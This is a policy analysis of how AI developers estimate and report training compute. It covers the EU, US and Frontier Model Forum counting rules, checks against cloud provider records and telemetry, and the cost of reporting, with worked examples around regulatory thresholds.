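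The gap between two estimates of a model's training compute doesn't measure the error in either one, because nobody knows the true totals for these 23 models and both estimates could be too low. Developers should be able to estimate compute more accurately from their own logs than outsiders can from published details, but the public evidence doesn't show how much more accurately.

The Commission's 30% margin would still allow roughly the factor of 2. If the true total is 10^25 FLOP, a report can be as low as 0.77 × 10^25 or as high as 1.43 × 10^25, and the true total will still be within 30% of the reported figure. Two acceptable reports on the same run could therefore differ by a factor of about 1.9.

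Erben and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by having developers report both estimates and letting regulators use an average. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) in the main text of their study, but an annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. If a developer's hardware estimate is 1.3 × 10^25 and its parameter estimate is 0.8 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, below it. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose one of the two means in advance.

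Such cases matter little for a model well above the threshold, but for a model close to it, an error of a few percent can decide whether the developer has to notify the Commission. The study gives these cases little weight, arguing that thresholds are meant to distinguish tenfold differences, so doubling an estimate from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 changes little.

### The tenfold test

Erben and colleagues also propose using the two estimates to catch false reports. Under their proposal, a regulator should treat it as evidence of non-compliance if a developer's two estimates differ by more than a factor of 10 or conflict with other information it has disclosed. The test has to allow some difference, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, but a threshold of 10 is much looser than that.

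A developer that used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold, could report that figure truthfully by the hardware method but claim only 0.32 × 10^25 by the parameter method. The two figures differ by a factor of 9.7, so the developer would pass the check. Their geometric mean is just under 10^25, so the study's averaging rule would also put the model below the threshold.

A developer could hide compute from both methods by falsifying an input to each. For the sample run, it could claim 4 trillion tokens instead of 14 trillion, and 11% utilisation instead of 40%. The parameter method would then give 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware method 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two false estimates would differ by only about 3%. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures cannot reliably detect fraud.

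A regulator would do better to check whether each input is plausible. Utilisation of 11% is far below the usual range. Even at 20%, the bottom of that range, 16,384 chips running for 60 days would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could get around this check only by also lying about its chips or dates, which a cloud provider's bill records.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could make a third estimate itself, from energy use. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the sample run uses about 35 million kilowatt-hours, and dividing that by 1.5 gives back its accelerator-hours. The regulator would still need to know utilisation to turn those hours into FLOP, so energy figures are mostly useful for checking the number of chips and how long they ran.

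### Which operations should count?

According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data (data generated by other models), and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. These techniques can use a lot of compute, and the rules often don't specify how to count it.

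Whether to count recomputation is perhaps the simplest dispute. During training, a chip can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If it recalculates all of them, it performs roughly one extra forward pass, so the factor of 6 becomes 8 and the sample run rises from 3.36 × 10^25 to 4.48 × 10^25 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum leaves this work out because it doesn't make the model more capable, and the Commission says developers need not include it.

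Critics of the Forum's rules object to this exclusion, to leaving out discarded branches and to letting the method depend on context. They define development broadly, to include preparing data, building the software around a model and testing it, and argue that the exclusions would let developers hide large parts of that process from regulators.

The objection seems weak for recomputation, since counting it would give two identical models different totals if one developer had more memory. It is stronger for discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer trains and then abandons. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of experiments and unreleased models. A regulator learns little about how much compute a company has from a rule that ignores that process.

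A total that included every experiment would be a poor guide to how capable one model is. Developers would also have to decide how to divide an experiment's compute between the models that benefited from it. The Commission lets developers leave out experiments that help the final model only through lessons people learned from them. But if a developer reuses parameters from an abandoned branch in the final model, the compute used to train those parameters counts.

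The rules differ more sharply on synthetic data. The Forum's brief has no rule for it. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that could be reused to train other models. They argue that it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, and that developers who generate data themselves shouldn't be treated differently from those who buy it. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private data, including discarded samples, but not publicly accessible data. The AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission had less freedom than an independent study.

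Under the Commission's approach, a developer just above the threshold could fall below it by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. A developer may also be unable to count the compute used to generate data it bought. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports its compute in unusual detail, lists about 3,500 chip-hours for generating training tasks and data, plus about $2,800 paid for access to other companies' models. The dollar figure doesn't show how many operations those models performed.

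The Forum gives no specific guidance on reinforcement learning. The Commission has no separate rule for it either, but its general principle is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, which seems to include the compute used to generate the answers a model learns from. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the separate models that score those answers, but doesn't mention the compute used to run them. *Thomson* counts the compute used to run them as a separate block of 32 chips for each stage of reinforcement learning.

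Counting rules can differ most for models built from other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission says the compute behind all the combined parameters should count, which appears to mean 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let developers hide compute, but they had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

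Published compute figures differ in which stages of training they count. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, compares the model's training compute with that of other models. The model's total includes pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning but excludes reinforcement learning. The figures for some of the other models cover only one later stage of training, and the report warns that the stages differ.

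### Two honest reports on opposite sides of a threshold

The table's example is a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, smaller than the one in the sample run. Its developer pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens, including some generated by a separate model with 400 billion parameters. The separate model generated 1 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of answers and trains on a quarter of them.

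| Work | FLOP | Narrow reading of the Forum's rules | Commission's guidelines | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Training on its own answers | 0.3 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing those answers | 0.4 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
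| Recomputation in pre-training | 3.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Optional, left out here | Counted |
| An abandoned branch | 1.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Optional, left out here | Counted |
| **Total** | | **0.93 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^25** | **1.45 × 10^25** |

A reporter who followed the Forum's rules narrowly would put the model below the EU threshold, and one who followed the Commission's guidelines would put it above, even if both used the same logs and made no arithmetic mistakes. Under the Commission's guidelines, the synthetic data that the developer discarded is enough to move the total over the threshold. If the Commission counted only the tenth that the developer kept, the total would be 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP.

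Smaller omissions can also change a model's legal status. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20%. If a model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out 4% keeps it above the 10^25 threshold, but leaving out 15% lowers it to 0.94 × 10^25.

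Two reporters can follow the Commission's guidelines and report different figures for the same model, because the Commission says that developers need not include recomputation but doesn't tell them to remove it. Suppose the chips recalculated all their intermediate results during pre-training to save memory, and there is no other compute to count. One reporter uses the parameter method and gets 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The other uses the hardware method with utilisation readings from the chips and gets 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because those readings include the recalculated work.

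## How can a cloud provider's records check a developer's report?

A cloud provider can calculate the most training compute a customer could have used from the number of chips the customer rented and the length of the rental. With monitoring data such as power draw, it can often tell whether the chips were training a model and estimate how heavily they were used. It can do this without reading the customer's code or data. For the sample run, the rental record alone gives a maximum just below 10^26 FLOP but can't show whether the run used more than 10^25. No published study appears to measure how often developers' and cloud providers' records of training compute disagree.

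### What a cloud provider can see

In 2024, Heim and colleagues assessed four checks that cloud providers could make on their customers. The table shows what data each check needs and how feasible they judged it to be.

| Check | Data needed | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Names, addresses, identity documents, payment details, network addresses | Likely feasible for customers renting at large scale, if the process is rigorous |
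| Whether the work is training | Type and number of machines, hours, power draw, traffic between machines, sometimes chip utilisation | Likely feasible for large pre-training and inference jobs |
| How many operations the work took | The same data, plus counters on the chips | Feasible for large pre-training and inference jobs |
| Details such as the training data or model design | The customer's code and data | Not possible without reading them |

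These ratings are expert judgements, not the results of trials.

Customers can fake ordinary account details fairly easily. But few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a cloud provider can investigate each of them. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. A regulator would need these checks to match a bill to a developer, because the name on the bill may belong to a subsidiary or a reseller.

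Cluster size is the simplest way to pick out such customers. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. That looks too high, because an H100's peak speed is close to the 10^15 FLOP per second assumed for the sample run, and at that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough. A cloud provider that investigated only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could cross the threshold.

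A provider can make a theoretical estimate of operations by applying the hardware method to billing data and assuming a utilisation rate. It can make a more precise, empirical estimate from machine readings, such as the chips' instruction counters, memory traffic or power draw. Power draw is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Both methods give only an upper bound for any one model, because the provider can't know which operations contributed to it.

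The most common utilisation reading can also mislead, because Nvidia's standard software reports the share of time a chip was doing any work, not the share of its peak speed it reached. A chip in the sample run could show 95% on that measure while running at 40% of its peak speed. A provider that used the 95% would estimate 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the 60 days of training, more than twice the correct figure.

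### Telling training from other work

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, exchange results in regular patterns, and send little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers ask large customers what they intend to run, automatically check their answers against monitoring data, and investigate unclear cases.

The best result they cited in 2024 was 95% accuracy, for software that told apart AI jobs with ten different model designs. They expected worse results in practice because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few types of cluster, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

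Later tests checked whether a chip was training a model at all, which is more relevant here. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they took nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. At those rates, if 10 of the 1,000 largest jobs on a cloud were undeclared training runs, the software would flag all or nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 30 others.

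Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest jobs, which included training disguised as other work. The largest machines in the test had eight chips, so it is also unclear how well the method would work on a cluster of 16,384 chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) monitored a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, with a probe clamped around its power cables. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models new to their software. An operator can't falsify these readings through its own software, but someone has to install and guard the probe.

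A regulator would rarely get that close to the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore modelled a single meter on a whole facility's power supply (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results, so the facility's power draw pulses regularly. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it, and they have not yet tested it on measurements from a real facility.

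An ordinary cloud provider doesn't need an outside meter, because it can trust its own readings. A meter would be more useful where a developer owns its chips and no separate company keeps a record. But all these methods detect only that training took place, not how much there was or which model the chips were training.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems with classifying customers' work: protecting their privacy, and stopping them from gaming the classification. The 2026 tests are good progress on privacy because they use only physical readings. The results on disguised training are encouraging, but probably too uneven for a regulator to rely on them alone.

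### Reconciling the sample run

Suppose the developer reports 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the sample run and a regulator asks the cloud provider to check it. The provider first confirms that both companies mean the same cluster, chips and dates. The 27.5 million accelerator-hours on its bill give a ceiling of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's figure is about 34% of the ceiling, which leaves 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP to explain.

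| Item | FLOP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip at peak speed for 70 days | 9.9 × 10^25 | Bill and chip datasheet |
| Less: ten days without training | 1.4 × 10^25 | Job logs, power and traffic readings |
| Less: unused speed during 60 days of training | 5.1 × 10^25 | Chip counters, or the developer's token count |
| **Training compute reported** | **3.4 × 10^25** | Developer's filing |

The developer's logs should show 23.6 million accelerator-hours of training, which leaves 3.9 million for the other ten days. The developer may have used those hours to set up the cluster, replace faulty chips or test the finished model, or it may have left the chips idle. It may also have been answering users' questions or training something else. Monitoring data can help distinguish some of these uses, since idle chips draw much less power and a model that serves users exchanges more data with the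 internet. A second training run would produce much the same monitoring data as the first. At 40% utilisation it would use about 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider couldn't tell whether it produced a separate small model or was training that the developer should have included in its report.

Most of the gap comes from the 60 days of training. If the chips' counters confirm that the chips averaged 40% of peak speed, the provider has explained that part of the gap. If the counters show 53%, both companies may still be right, because the chips may have recalculated intermediate results, and the developer is allowed to leave that work out of its report. Without counters, the provider can say only that 40% is in the middle of the usual range of 20% to 60%.

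The same arithmetic makes a very low report hard to defend. Suppose the developer had reported 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9% of the ceiling. At 40% utilisation, that much training takes about 6 million accelerator-hours, so the developer would have to explain what it did with the other 21 million. Developers do sometimes pay for capacity they don't use, so the gap wouldn't prove the report false, but it would give the regulator a specific question to ask.

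### Which thresholds the rental record can settle

The ceiling of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is less than 1% below California's threshold of 10^26. The rental record alone seems to show that the developer didn't cross the threshold, provided the bill covers every chip and every hour. One more day, or about 150 more chips, would lift the ceiling above the threshold.

If the chips could have run at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, the ceiling would roughly double to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rental record would no longer be enough to answer the question. The conclusion also fails if the developer trained part of the model on another cluster or fine-tuned it after the rental ended.

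If the cluster ran at 60% of its stated peak speed, the top of the usual range for utilisation, it would perform 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 70 days. That is well below 10^26, but it is not a strict limit because it relies on how clusters usually perform.

The rental record can't show whether training a model reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The cluster could reach it in about 7 days at peak speed. But at 40% utilisation, a developer could train a smaller model for two weeks without reaching it, use the cluster for other work for the remaining eight weeks, and receive the same bill as if it had trained one model for all ten.

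Adding monitoring data could show whether a model crossed the threshold, even without a utilisation reading. If power and traffic readings show that the whole cluster was training for 60 days, the total must be above 10^25 FLOP unless average utilisation was below 12%. The provider would still need to know that the developer was training only one model, because four models trained for 15 days each would use 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP apiece, and none would cross the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer in this position give the cloud provider a breakdown of its use, which the provider can compare with its own readings.

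A cloud provider's records and a developer's report can agree and both be incomplete if part of the training took place elsewhere and the developer didn't report it.

### Can customers check their cloud bills?

Cloud customers have long had the opposite problem, because the company that charges them also measures their usage. *A Peer to Peer Protocol for Online Dispute Resolution over Storage Consumption* (Mihoob and Molina-Jimenez, 2009) describes an alternative it calls bilateral accounting, which works like bilateral reporting but is used to check bills. If the two totals for a period differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the software searches for the cause before any person gets involved.

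The protocol was designed for a simple storage service to which customers could only upload files. Even then, two honest companies could report different totals, because they might start and end a period at different moments, or a file sent just before the end of one period might arrive in the next. The software first exchanges the start and end times and recalculates, then corrects for the upload delay. If the totals still differ, it passes the dispute to people.

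Transmission delays of a fraction of a second hardly matter for a cluster rented for weeks, but differences in when each side ends a reporting period could. If the developer and cloud provider in the sample run ended a period one day apart, their totals for it would differ by about 393,000 accelerator-hours, though the difference would disappear once they compared the whole rental. Mihoob and Molina-Jimenez also require both sides to use the same published formula, which for training compute would mean agreeing in advance on which operations count.

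Recent research has concentrated on bills for inference, where a customer pays by the token to use a model that another company runs. The customer often can't see what it is paying for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a case where 2,624 of 2,950 billable tokens were hidden reasoning, so the customer could see only 11% of the output it paid for. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a company could inflate the number of hidden tokens without improving its answers, and calls for audits that judge whether the count is plausible without revealing the reasoning.

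A customer's records can closely match the provider's bill if the customer keeps good logs. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), the researchers' log of 14,125 requests came to 0.085% less than the provider's billing export. The log recorded a request only when the answer arrived, so it missed requests that they sent and then abandoned. The estimates in *Harness or Model?* (2026) came within 2–4% of the amount billed on an OpenAI account, where the usage records were almost complete, but 25–29% of the spending on an Anthropic account remained unexplained.

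Companies that resell access to other companies' models may be less reliable. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten of them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices implied, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. The researchers calculated the expected charges from token counts that the resellers reported, so the comparison would not reveal an inflated count.

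Errors on individual charges partly cancel out over a whole bill. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) describes a meter for inference whose error on single requests starts at about 6% and grows when the load on the machines varies. Over a customer's bill, the median error was at most 2.0%, and the largest error in each test was between 0.5% and 4.7%. Consistent errors don't cancel out. If a cloud provider assumed 50% utilisation for the sample run instead of 40%, its estimate would be 25% too high however long the run lasted.

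*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) tests reconciliation on a month of synthetic bills containing planted errors of known size. When 6.56% of the spending had no matching usage record, the method put the unexplained share at 6.33%. It also found a 3% overcharge to the cent. The method works when both ledgers describe the same events in compatible units, but comparing a developer's FLOP with a cloud provider's accelerator-hours also requires the utilisation.

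A bill can also be wrong when every receipt behind it is genuine. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reseller that charges for one request twice and leaves out another. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the two companies jointly sign a record whenever one passes a request to the other. An auditor then matches each accepted request to exactly one charge. Whoever holds a signed record can send it straight to the auditor, which exposes an omission even if the bill adds up. In tests with five AI models, throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of normal.

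For a rented cluster, the developer and the cloud provider could both sign a record each time machines are handed over or returned. This would prevent most disputes about how many hours the developer had the machines, but the record would not show how heavily the chips were used.

### How often do real records disagree?

No one appears to have published how often developers' and cloud providers' records of AI training compute disagree. Current laws don't require anyone to compare them, and companies that settle billing disputes privately have little reason to publish the results. Error rates for AI usage charges are a poor substitute because they concern money owed for inference.

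The closest real system is probably the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a network of data centres that processes data from the particle-physics experiments at CERN. As *HEPScore* (2023) explains, each site reports the processor time it supplied, and the grid multiplies this by a benchmark score for the site's machines. The funding agencies receive the results every month. The experiments also keep records of the jobs they ran, so the supplier and the user both have records of the same computing.

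The records have often disagreed. Andreeva writes in *How we can improve accounting data quality?* that the sites, the experiments and the central system still had inconsistent data after many years of work. In feedback published by CERN, the ATLAS experiment reported that it often found discrepancies and that CERN's own figures were "not correct 2 times out of 3" over more than five years. Some sites reported that processors were busy for 250% of the elapsed time.

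Another presentation from CERN is more positive, describing "pretty good consistency" between one experiment's data and the central records. ATLAS's figure of two out of three is an informal remark with no stated tolerance, so it isn't strictly a mismatch rate.

Mistakes by both users and suppliers have caused some of these disagreements. According to notes from a WLCG meeting, one experiment failed to multiply running time by the number of processor cores when recording 4% of jobs. If those jobs had used eight cores each, the others one, and all had lasted equally long, the recorded total would have been about 22% too low. The CMS experiment (2018) reported that a software bug at an American site had recorded processor hours incorrectly and that nobody could recover the true numbers. *Accounting Verification* (Gordon, 2014) adds that it was unclear how the central system counted failed jobs.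 A similar problem arises in counting training that a developer discards after a restart.

AI training should be easier to reconcile in some respects, because a large run occupies thousands of identical chips for weeks, while the grid handles many small jobs on mixed machines. But the grid's experience may not transfer to AI chips. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) reported that the experiments had never done accounting for graphics processors, which most AI developers use. The grid's members also had less reason to mislead each other than a developer close to a legal threshold would have.

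### Getting the records to a regulator

Erben and colleagues conclude that checking reports against cloud records is technically feasible in the EU but legally difficult. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even with a legal power to demand the records, the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States.

They therefore suggest considering a voluntary approach, in which the EU encourages developers to ask their cloud providers for data as proof of compliance. The cloud providers would have no legal duty to supply it, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to ask. Its refusal would attract attention only if most of its competitors had agreed to ask.

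Erben and colleagues also warn that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are closely integrated or belong to the same company. Comparing the two sets of records might still reveal an honest mistake, but would offer little protection against a deliberately false report.

Another possible route is American export control law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer. The audits would apply if the US government limited how much compute foreign cloud providers could sell to certain customers as a condition of buying American chips. Twice a year, a provider would calculate each large customer's FLOP from its machine logs, check the total against the accelerator-hours it had billed, and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited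 auditor. Providers would probably also have to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud, so that someone could add up a customer's use across several providers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. The audits would not amount to bilateral reporting, because the cloud provider would be comparing its own logs with its own bills. To check a developer's report, the Bureau would also need the developer's figure, and would have to allow for the difference between the compute a customer used for everything it ran and the compute used to train one model. The proposal lets a provider that can't measure utilisation assume a default value, which could widen that difference.

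## What does reporting cost, and who pays?

Reporting training compute probably costs a large developer little compared with the training itself. In 2024 US officials estimated that quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about $39,000 to $52,000 per company. Trade groups called this far too low, but no company appears to have published its own figure. The official estimates leave out the risk of exposing trade secrets, which may matter more to companies than staff time.

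### Quarterly reports from developers

The 5,000-hour figure comes from the Federal Register notice for the abandoned reporting proposal for developers and cluster owners. The notice says between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds, but it doesn't explain how the Bureau of Industry and Security arrived at the figure. The Bureau planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, which may be why it published no fuller analysis.

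Three trade groups divided the estimated 5,000 hours of reporting work among 15 companies and got about 333 hours per company. All three argued that this is too low, but none offered its own estimate. CCIA, whose members include large cloud providers, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the software industry group SIIA, says its members' experience suggests reporting would take considerably more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reaches the same conclusion after surveying members.

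The official total of 5,000 hours works out to an average of at least 333 hours per company, though the Chamber calls 333 the maximum. If only five companies had shared the total, they would have averaged 1,000 hours each.

The notice doesn't give a wage either, but the Bureau's separate proposal for cloud providers uses $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Both are average US wages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. At those rates, 333 hours cost between $39,000 and $52,000. Engineers who train leading models earn far more than an average operations manager, so the true cost is probably higher. At $500 an hour, it would be about $167,000.

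Even that is small compared with the cost of a cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that chips rent for $2 per accelerator-hour. The 27.5 million accelerator-hours in the sample run would then cost about $55 million, roughly a thousand times the official reporting cost. Even if reporting cost ten times the official figure, it would be less than 1% of the rental. The sample run is also only about a third of the size that would have triggered the proposed rule.

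Most of the 333 hours probably had little to do with compute, since the Bureau also planned to ask about security and safety tests. The Chamber expected companies to need input from lawyers and from the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand. A developer that keeps good logs can calculate its training compute much faster than all these groups can agree on a report.

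### Reports from cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a much more detailed estimate for its cloud proposal, which would have made American providers verify foreign customers and report large training runs. The table shows the combined yearly cost to all American providers, with one-off costs spread over ten years at 7% interest.

| Work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
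| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $0.4 million |
| Designing a customer identification programme | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying it each year | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Explaining the rule to foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| **Processing reports from resellers and on training runs** | **$25,525** | **$15.2 million** |
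| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171.7 million** |

The Bureau's headline cost range is $270,672 to $171.7 million, with the low end taken from a second calculation at 3% interest. Processing reports makes up about 9% of the total at either end, and identifying customers makes up nearly all the rest.

The range is wide mainly because the Bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low estimate assumes 25 cloud providers. Its high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, although the Bureau admits most of them probably don't resell cloud computing. For processing reports, the estimated number of companies ranges from about 6 to 1,378, while the yearly cost per company ranges only from about $4,100 to $11,000. Some other items have a second source of uncertainty. The cost of checking customers, for example, also depends on whether a provider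 opens 100 or 1,000 relevant accounts a year.

The high estimate is therefore of very little use for judging the cost of compute reporting. If all 25 known providers had to process reports, and each spent the full $11,000, the total would be $275,000 a year.

### Can a provider report a training run in 20 minutes?

The same document allows an average of 20 minutes for a cloud provider to report one training run, which costs $39 at the operations manager's rate. The report would have included the customer's identity and owners, how it paid, and the internet addresses it used to manage its account. It would also have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the trained model was protected.

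Elsewhere, the Bureau estimates that each provider that processes reports will need 28 to 80 staff hours a year, with 8 to 40 for an operations manager and 20 to 40 for a lawyer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of twenty minutes per report, because the hours also cover collecting reports and identification programmes from foreign resellers. Even 28 hours would be enough for 84 twenty-minute reports, far more than most providers would have had to file if the rule covered only the largest models, so most of the time was presumably for resellers' paperwork and legal advice.

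A provider might well need only 20 minutes if it copied the number of operations from its customer, but the copied figure would be useless as a check on the customer. Making its own estimate, as in the reconciliation of the sample run, would take longer.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web-hosting companies, asked for this cheaper version. It argued that providers can't see what their customers run and should be allowed to rely on a customer's statement about whether its model is covered. Many of the coalition's members are small, and some may have no useful monitoring. The claim that they can't see what customers run is less convincing for providers with clusters of thousands of linked chips, because large training runs leave clear patterns in power use and network traffic.

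The Coalition also pointed out that the proposal didn't yet define which models were large enough to report. It warned that without a definition, providers would have to treat every AI-related deal with a foreign customer as reportable. The cost of reporting would then depend much more on the number of reports than on the minutes spent on each.

The Bureau expected 500 notifications a year and allowed two officials 10 hours each to review one, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000 a year, but the document gives $409,200, which would be correct for four hours each. Even at four hours each, the two officials would together have spent 24 times as long reviewing a notification as a provider would supposedly have spent writing a training report.

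### What companies said about their own costs

An unnamed member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller cloud provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a customer identification programme. This is the closest thing to a company's own figure. The Bureau had allowed 80 hours, or $9,440, to develop one. Much of the gap is probably because the member counted changes to the provider's sign-up systems, while the Bureau counted a manager's time.

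Neither figure is for compute reporting. A provider that opens thousands of small accounts needs software to check identities, but one that rents whole clusters to a few developers could check them by hand. The Coalition cites a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the Bureau's figure of $39. Spending $4,500 would be far too much for an ordinary cloud customer but negligible for one spending $55 million on a cluster.

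Other replies are less specific. CCIA warned of "substantial compliance costs" from the cloud proposal, and NetChoice (2024), another trade group, called the proposal's identity checks "hugely burdensome", but neither gave a figure. Microsoft wanted the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

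The trade groups represent companies that would have had to do the reporting, so they had a reason to stress the burden. But the official figure of 5,000 hours isn't strong evidence either, because nobody can check how the Bureau reached it. It could easily be too low, as the trade groups say, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor before reporting became a significant part of the cost of training a leading model.

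No published EU estimate appears to isolate the cost of reporting compute. The extra cost may be modest for a developer that already has to write technical documentation, particularly if it starts keeping the right logs before training. Working out afterwards how much compute went into discarded synthetic data would be much harder. A developer that reports in several jurisdictions may have to calculate its total more than once, because the counting rules differ. SIIA and CCIA asked the Bureau to base its method on the Frontier Model Forum's. That would have made reporting consistent within the United States, but not with the EU.

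### A simple cost model

Bilateral reporting adds a cost that the official estimates don't include, because someone has to investigate when the two records disagree. The yearly cost for one developer and one cloud provider can be written as:

Cost = S + n × (r + m × d)

S is the set-up cost, spread over the years the system is in use, and n is the number of reports a year. r is the cost of preparing one report on both sides, m is the mismatch rate, and d is the cost of resolving one mismatch.

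The numbers in the next table are invented. Set-up takes the two companies 1,000 hours, spread over five years. They report four times a year and spend 40 hours on each report, about half what the official estimate implies for a quarterly report that also covers security and safety tests. Resolving a mismatch takes 250 hours.

| Hours a year | 8% mismatch rate | 50% mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 200 | 200 |
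| Preparing reports | 160 | 160 |
| Resolving mismatches | 80 | 500 |
| **Total** | **440** | **860** |

At the Bureau's hourly rates, the total is $52,000 to $69,000 in the first case and $101,000 to $135,000 in the second. Mismatches cost more than the reports themselves once m exceeds r/d, which is 16% here.

The regulator partly controls the mismatch rate through the tolerance it sets. With a tolerance of 30%, most honest reports would probably match, but with a tolerance of 5%, the two companies would often have to explain differences that the rules allow, such as those caused by recomputation. They would probably spend much less time on such a difference the second time because they would already know the cause. A mismatch caused by missing logs could be expensive every time.

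Deadlines can also raise the cost. Under the proposal for developers, a company would have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to answer a request for clarification. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30. Someone who understands the training logs would have to be available at short notice, perhaps during the next training run.

### Separate links or one hub

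The model covers one pair of companies, but a developer may rent from several cloud providers, and each provider may serve several developers. Linking each of 15 developers separately to each of 25 providers would take 375 links (15 × 25), while connecting them all to one central system would take 40 (15 + 25).

In practice the difference would be smaller, because no developer rents from all 25 providers. If each developer used three providers, there would be 45 separate links, only five more than the 40 connections to a hub.

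The hub looks better if the market is concentrated. The Bureau believed that four large companies dominated the American market for rented computing. If all 15 developers rented from all four, they would need 60 direct links, compared with 19 connections through a hub. If each developer rented from only one of the four, they would need 15 direct links, and a hub would require more connections than that.

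A direct link between a developer and its cloud provider may also cost less than a connection to a hub. The two companies already exchange bills and have staff who deal with each other, so they could add compute reporting to those arrangements. With a hub, every company would have to convert its records to a common format.

A central system also doesn't reduce the number of records to compare. If 15 developers each rent from three providers, there are still 45 pairs of records, and a mismatch takes just as long to investigate. In the cost model, fewer connections would lower S but wouldn't by themselves change m or d.

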